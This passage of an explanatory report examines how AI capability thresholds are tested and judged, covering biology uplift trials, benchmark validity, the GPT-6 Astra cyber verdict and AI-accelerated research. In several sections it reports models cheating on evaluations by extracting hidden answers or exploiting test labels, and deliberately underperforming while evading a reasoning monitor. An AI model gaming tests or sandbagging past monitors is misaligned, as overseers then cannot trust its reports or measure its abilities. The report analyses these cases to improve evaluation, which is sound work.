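The first factor reflects how much error the researchers will tolerate. Hong and colleagues accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real effect, which makes the factor about 8.6. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The formula then gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for. They would have needed about 350 per group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the 350 to roughly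 600.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been without them, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level.

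The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

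Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The ratio also can't be multiplied across steps. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a ratio of 2.9, but the estimate for the core sequence from the same model was 1.32.

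The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely for these beginners and these models. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of about ten points to a gain of about seven. The models would therefore have been below a threshold that required a gain of at least ten points on this proxy, but the trial could not have shown whether they met a threshold of five. OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" does not specify either number.

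A gain too small for the trial to detect could still matter. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, a model that raised attackers' chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points reached a government's risk limit. Gains in the exercise are not on the same scale as gains in a real attack, but no affordable trial could directly measure a change that small.

The result may also understate what the models could do for more skilful users. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have been able to tell. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped much. Some of the tasks were simpler than real laboratory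 work, so the results may not carry over to a complete project.

In a post for METR (2026), a leader of the trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted. This would work only if a company could still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it could not do with a model that anyone can download.

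### Help on paper and help in the laboratory

Computer-based studies have found larger effects. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people were not getting the most out of the models even on tasks that required no lab work.

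Developers' own studies have also mostly used written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts who had doctorates and 50 students. Some of each group received a research version of the model, and the others had only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

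Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a study of 33 PhD-level biologists who worked on laboratory protocols and plans for catastrophic scenarios, with or without AI models. Those with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, while those with only the internet earned 37%. The AI group's average was 1.7 times as high, or 27 percentage points higher, but neither figure shows that more plans would have worked. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a fatal mistake, and the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

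The Anthropic study tested a newer model than Hong and colleagues did, but its participants were experts working on paper, so it doesn't show how novices in a laboratory would do with a newer model. As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public.

### When the baseline moves

Uplift depends on what people could do without the model. Suppose two in 1,000 beginners could complete a dangerous project with the tools of 2021, and 12 in 1,000 could with a certain model. The model's uplift is ten per 1,000. If better search engines later raise the number who could succeed without the model to six, its uplift falls to six per 1,000. The model may then drop below a threshold even though it is as capable as before and just as many of its users succeed.

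Earlier models can have the same effect. In this invented series, a model crosses the threshold if it adds at least ten successes per 1,000.

| Best tool available | Successes per 1,000 | Gain over tools of 2021 | Gain over previous tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Model 4 | 20 | 18 | 8 |

Model 3 crosses the threshold with the fixed baseline, but no model crosses it with the moving one, even though ten times as many people succeed at the end as at the beginning. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that total risk can become unacceptable in this way, and notes that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

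OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, though the company's rewrite of its framework may change that. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, CB-2, uses the best AI models of 2023. Other companies use more recent tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft considers what a model adds to other available tools, including models that anyone can currently download, and that Amazon makes a similar comparison with public research and existing tools. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model", so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one.

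A company can also use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and a moving one to decide how to respond. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if another developer has released an equally capable model without comparable protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could verify this, because it would need to know its rival's capabilities and safeguards. Some risks also grow with the number of users, and people might combine two models to do something that neither could do alone.

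There is still a good argument for the moving baseline. If anyone can download Model 3, withholding Model 4 prevents eight successes per 1,000, not 18. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, but that a moving one may allow "risk creep". A regulator deciding on a single release needs the moving baseline, which measures what that release adds. A regulator deciding whether society needs more protection needs the fixed baseline, which measures how much AI has added altogether. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies count the systems they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

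In European transport regulation, a principle known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. The moving baseline for AI models has the opposite effect, because it rises when dangerous help becomes easier to get, which makes the next model look safer.

A fixed baseline is easier to define than to test. Researchers can block AI tools, as Hong and colleagues did, but they cannot restore the internet of 2021 or remove what participants have learned from AI. They could compare a new AI group with an old control group, such as the one from 2025 in which 6.6% succeeded. But the two groups might differ in education or experience, because participants would not have been randomly assigned between them.

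A legislator could avoid the baseline by setting a threshold only for the success rate of people who have the model, but that threshold could be crossed even if most people would succeed without the model. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, but so did 55.3% of the control group, which had only the internet, so both groups would have crossed a threshold of 50%.

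## From test results to a verdict that a threshold is crossed

Once a trial or a set of tasks has produced a score, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The score can be misleading. A model may fail despite having the ability if the testers did not manage to bring it out, and it may pass without the ability if the test measured something else.

In an invented example, a regulator gives a model a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability before testing it. The table gives the updated probability after each test result.

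| Quality of the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of models with the ability pass, and 5% of those without | 92% | 30% |
| Better elicitation: 95% with the ability pass, and 5% without | 95% | 5% |
| Worse proxy: 60% with the ability pass, and 30% without | 67% | 36% |

Better elicitation makes a failed test much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it barely changes how strongly a pass shows that the model has it. Using a worse proxy mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, leaving a one-in-three chance that a model that passes cannot do the real task.

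### Elicitation and construct validity

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a failure of elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goal the player has to work out without instructions. The official testing software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it used the same settings as its own products, so anyone relying on the lower score would have badly underestimated what the model could do for a customer.

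The opposite problem is poor construct validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something, like intelligence, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from test results.

Construct validity is hard to achieve even when the ability sounds simple. Gekker and colleagues consider testing whether a model can discover security flaws by giving it a program that contains one. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may have memorized it. If the model can search the internet, it may find a description of the flaw, in which case success shows that it can exploit known flaws but not that it can discover new ones. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

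OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case from ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks on known flaws. In one task, Astra was given a description of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the program, achieving the required result without using the ability the task was designed to test. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the perfect score.

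Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model that deliberately did worse on one would look safer than it is. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can underperform deliberately, not that it tends to. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on its own initiative.

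### Scores that depend on later choices

A threshold defined as a score on a benchmark can still leave the verdict open, because the score can depend on how the test is run. Suppose the threshold is a score of at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The results also varied with how much reasoning the model was set to do.

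| Reasoning setting | Standard software | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra misses the threshold at every setting with the standard software and passes at every setting with OpenAI's features. ARC Prize explains that the standard software is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the other version measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A safety threshold needs the latter measurement, because users will have those tools. Cost is no reason to exclude it either, since the run with OpenAI's features that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the standard run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

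Many reports mixed results from the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the standard software. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard software, is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain. Even a perfect score would leave the question of construct validity open, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

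How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more than the software they use. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual software. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits faults in the test or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

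| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

If the threshold were one 40-hour working week, the model would fall well short of it under METR's standard rule but cross it under the other two. None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's proposal to discard outputs that were not attempts at the task. But excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time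 work.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, which is when a threshold matters most. METR also depended on OpenAI for the benchmark scores, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

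Sometimes the tasks in a test are faulty. SWE-bench Pro measures whether a model can complete tasks from the history of real software projects by making changes that pass hidden tests. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and software engineers, five per task, separately reviewed them and found 249 broken (34.1%).

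The faults distort scores in both directions. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions leave out, so a correct solution fails. Others check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set, and the agents in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. If they passed all of them, their success rate on sound tasks was only 50.3/70, or 72%. If they passed only about a third, it was close to 100%. A regulator with a threshold of 90% on sound tasks could not tell from the overall score whether these models had crossed it.

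A model can pass a broken task by remembering details from training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found that models did better on that older test when they had seen its problems in training, because they knew details missing from the instructions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. Models can also look up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

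The 30% estimate is uncertain. The detailed reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults elsewhere. The online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, however, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks that are easy to pass because their tests are weak.

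### What to do when the evidence is unclear

A decision rule specifies which verdict follows from which evidence. A regulator can require proof that a model has crossed the threshold, or can treat the threshold as crossed until the evidence rules that out with 95% confidence. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, a model that fails all 20 tasks in a test still counts as having crossed it under the second rule, because 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14% at that confidence level.

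The stricter rule suits dangerous abilities because missing one can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution. It also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since better evidence is the only way to avoid the safeguards. But if every new model gets nearly full marks, testers can't rule out that any of them has crossed the threshold, and the label no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest.

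OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. High is the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Astra exceeded the company's indicative mark on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy and is considering retiring them. It also says further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

On one of the three tests, the verdict depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the mark is 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%) and refused or evaded 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct to get a cautious upper limit of 90%. Leaving them out would have given 38 out of 44, or 86%, so Astra exceeds the mark unless refusals count as failures.

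A safety buffer is a margin below the threshold, and precautions begin when a model enters that margin. Developers need one because a model can improve between tests and tests may underestimate its abilities. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend measuring ability within a certain margin of the critical level as well as at that level.

The size of the buffer depends on how often the developer tests. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours and the developer tests every six months. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR measured from 2023, they grow by a factor of 2<sup>183/131</sup>, or about 2.6, between tests, so precautions have to start when the measured horizon reaches about three hours. If horizons double every 89 days, the faster rate METR measured from 2024, precautions have to start at just under two hours. Measurement error requires a further margin. For Claude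 Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was about twice the central estimate, and allowing for an error of that size would halve both starting points. Testing every month would make the buffer much smaller but cost more.

A verdict can include a margin of this kind for future models. METR concluded from its tests of GPT-5 that further small improvements on such models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and acting without human control. It later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at two hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged the model to be one of those small improvements. Such a verdict saves work, but it holds only while progress stays gradual and the developer makes no changes to how it builds or trains its models that matter for the risk.

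### The verdict on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied a "cannot rule out" rule to Astra's cyber abilities before it reached a firm conclusion. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announces that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The announcement cites internal tests from the previous few days and expert opinion, but gives no scores. OpenAI paused activities that did not meet its new security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools.

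Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra that it had held back while it tightened security. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The precautions had begun with the provisional verdict, so the 25 days between the two announcements did not delay them.

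The September announcement reported the perfect ExploitBench score and described the successful attacks on a browser and an operating system. The system card, published two days later, explained how OpenAI had carried them out. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

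After 29 hours Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. This success was therefore a poor proxy for breaking out of the public release. The experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

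An outside test produced a more mixed result. The security company Irregular tested the model with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical refer to hardened systems or targets.

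This does not refute OpenAI's verdict, since a failure against one target does not cancel a valid success against another. The remaining doubt is about the word "many" in the condition on finding and exploiting unknown flaws, because the system card describes OpenAI's own successes against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names and attack details, since the flaws might not have been repaired yet, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests without them. Outsiders can conclude that Astra can break into some very well-protected systems without expert guidance, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgment that this amounts to "many".

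### How testing effort affects delay

A developer that tests too little may learn of a crossing long after it happened, or never. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of this delay. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that a test can reveal an ability only if the AI system really has it. Let *y* be the system's true level, *y*\* the threshold, and *r*(*u*) the sensitivity of testing at level *u*. The probability that the tests reveal a crossing is

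1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral runs from *y*\* to *y*. Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level count. Tests below the threshold cannot reveal a crossing, and the system fails tests above its true level.

Bova and colleagues use an illustrative scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Systems advance one level per step of AI progress. They compare strong testing with testing a quarter as sensitive. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In two cases, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built harder tests.

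| Testing | Average delay, if detected | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very little | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very little | 1.27 steps | 40% |

If a step lasted four months, weak testing at every level would detect the crossing about six months late on average, compared with two months for strong testing. When weak testing also stops near level 6, the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because it excludes undetected crossings, which rise from fewer than one in ten to four in ten.

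Developers therefore need hard tests above the threshold as well as tests near it. METR's set of tasks has the weakness shown in the model, since its results are unreliable above 16 hours. OpenAI had the same problem and replaced two of its older hacking tests because the models had become too good at them. Using only the hardest tests doesn't solve the problem either. When Bova and colleagues reversed the pattern, with little testing up to level 6 and more beyond it, detection came about one step later than with equally strong testing at every level, and there was almost no warning before the threshold.

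The figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict real delays. Bova and colleagues assume no false alarms, so their model leaves out cheating, memorised answers and any other pass that does not reflect the ability. The model also requires testers to rank dangers correctly, which is difficult even within one field. For example, Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard but only 30% of those it had rated medium.

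### When to change a threshold

A developer who makes the choices in this section after seeing the results can use them to avoid an unwelcome verdict, even though most of them look like technical details. Suppose three ways of scoring a test would each wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, a developer free to choose among the results would find at least one that cleared the model 27% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>). Scores from the same data are not fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but it would still favour release.

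This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Bova and colleagues describe how a company facing a close deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then spend its remaining effort on tests that justify the dismissal. This risk is the main argument for Gekker and colleagues' advice to set thresholds while designing a test.

But a fixed test can turn out to be invalid, and a regulator who kept it for consistency would then be measuring the wrong thing. In one OpenAI test, a model had to find which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the testing software that included "single_true".

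It helps to separate the threshold from the tests and marks that testers use to judge it. OpenAI described Critical cyber ability the same way on 1 September as on 7 August, although it had announced in between that it would revise its framework. It did replace tests. In biology, it began preparing new ones before it started testing Astra, and it published the results of the old ones one last time so readers could check that the change had not reversed the verdict. Astra scored below the mark on both sets.

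The marks on the current tests are less secure. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and it set the marks for the three new tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. In the one test kept from the earlier set, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package DNA. Astra scored 0.528 on it and the mark is 0.6, so lowering the mark to 0.5 would put the model above it. On one of the new tests, about how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra's best score was 0.45 and the mark is 0.75, so only a large reduction in the mark would change the result.

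A developer could set rules in advance for revising a test. It could publish the reason for each change and the scores under the old and new versions. A change that makes the verdict stricter could apply at once, while one that makes it more lenient could wait until the next model, unless an outside reviewer confirms that the old test was faulty. This would sometimes keep safeguards on a harmless model for a few months, but it would stop a company from escaping a verdict by finding fault with the test only after its model has crossed the threshold.

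## Whether measured ability predicts effects

Even if valid tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such models may not have the effect that concerned the people who set it. The claim that they do is a separate, causal one. Researchers can now check that claim against monthly records of work in AI research and commercial software, but in military affairs they still rely mostly on history.

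### Faster work and faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have handed much of their work to AI. Claude writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure showing that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported all three figures itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

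These figures measure use and benchmarks measure ability, but neither measures how fast AI improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) makes this point about CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, but Anthropic says only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much such models speed up AI development.

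Anthropic's research threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross that threshold and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. In August, when Claude led 26% of the work, the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this partly on expectations for future models, so the statement does not establish that a sustained doubling had already happened.

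Estimating the acceleration requires comparing actual progress with the progress there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. One method is to ask the staff. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers reported about a fourfold gain, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Even honest answers can be too high. Suppose a researcher would have drawn two charts by hand but asks Claude for 20. If she counts the time that all 20 would have taken, she reports a tenfold gain, although her project gained only the time she would have spent on two charts, plus whatever the other 18 were worth.

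Anthropic also monitors its research for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the results among the evidence that Anthropic shared with METR but did not publish, so other outsiders cannot check them.

Another method is to give AI models a real research problem and measure their contribution. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, though it called this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000, enough by its estimate to pay a person for a speedup of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. This test is better evidence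 about research than the share of code that AI writes, because it measures training time saved.

### When AI progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It differs from the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, since AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further.

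The process they describe is a loop. A more capable model makes research more productive, the research produces more efficient algorithms, and these lead to a more capable model. The acceleration sustains itself if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, *b* is how strongly research effort responds to more capable models, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. If the product is below one, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and the acceleration fades.

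The authors set *a* at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and estimate *c* at 6.5. So *b* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

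Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no help when 3.7 Sonnet came out and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, their productivity grew by (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, per point. To reach the required rate, it would have had to grow about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high. The authors think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also concerns only people's work, and research needs computing power for experiments too. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour had that weight in research, making it four times as productive would raise research effort by a factor of 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

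But other inputs could reverse the conclusion. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three times. With research effort still tripling, *a* would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the required gain would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% derived from the survey. But research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and faster growth in effort would lower *a* and raise the required gain.

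An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. Their calculation is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, and it provides little evidence about the following year. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The model shows what evidence is missing. Companies could publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They could also randomly assign newer or older AI models to research teams. Comparing what the teams achieved would help measure *b*, which is now the least certain of the three numbers.

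### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for others to review and add to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 802 developers, which included 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

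The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use did not change. Their preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. On this estimate, AI accounts for less than half of the increase, even though the company could say it had reached its target.

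Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. The rest of the estimated gain was correlated with accumulated use, which is weaker evidence because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The tools were not randomly assigned, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

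Engineers probably did not reach the target by splitting the same work into more pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the additional code did for customers. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

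The effect also varied within the company with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. A claim about a model's effect on software development would therefore need to specify the age of the code, or something correlated with it, such as the programming languages.

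Three Claude models, each more capable than its predecessors, came out during the study period. If ability predicts output, output should have jumped after each release. The researchers could not isolate such jumps because each release coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The results show that developers produced more as they used AI more, but not that output rose because a model had passed a particular level of ability.

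Earlier studies differ even on whether AI makes developers faster or slower. He et al. cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, and a trial in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. They suggest that much of the difference in results comes from how long each study lasted and how old the code was.

### The slowest step

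More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software, because AI speeds up some steps in a process and leaves others as slow as before. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed to develop a feature, and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the job would be only 1.7 times faster. To double the speed of the whole, AI has to speed up steps that make up more than half of the original time. Knowing that Claude writes 80% of the code therefore tells us neither how much of the research time went into writing code nor how much faster that part has become.

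The Next Web reports that the constraint at Anthropic has moved to human code review. A study by He and colleagues measured the same shift at their company. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled twice as many. Developers also took about 20% longer to merge AI-written pull requests after the first human review than comparable ones.

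The company kept up mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

This relieved the bottleneck but also removed a human check. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though this measure could miss faults that take longer to appear.

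Public AI projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, but the rate was below 30% among the most heavily automated contributors.

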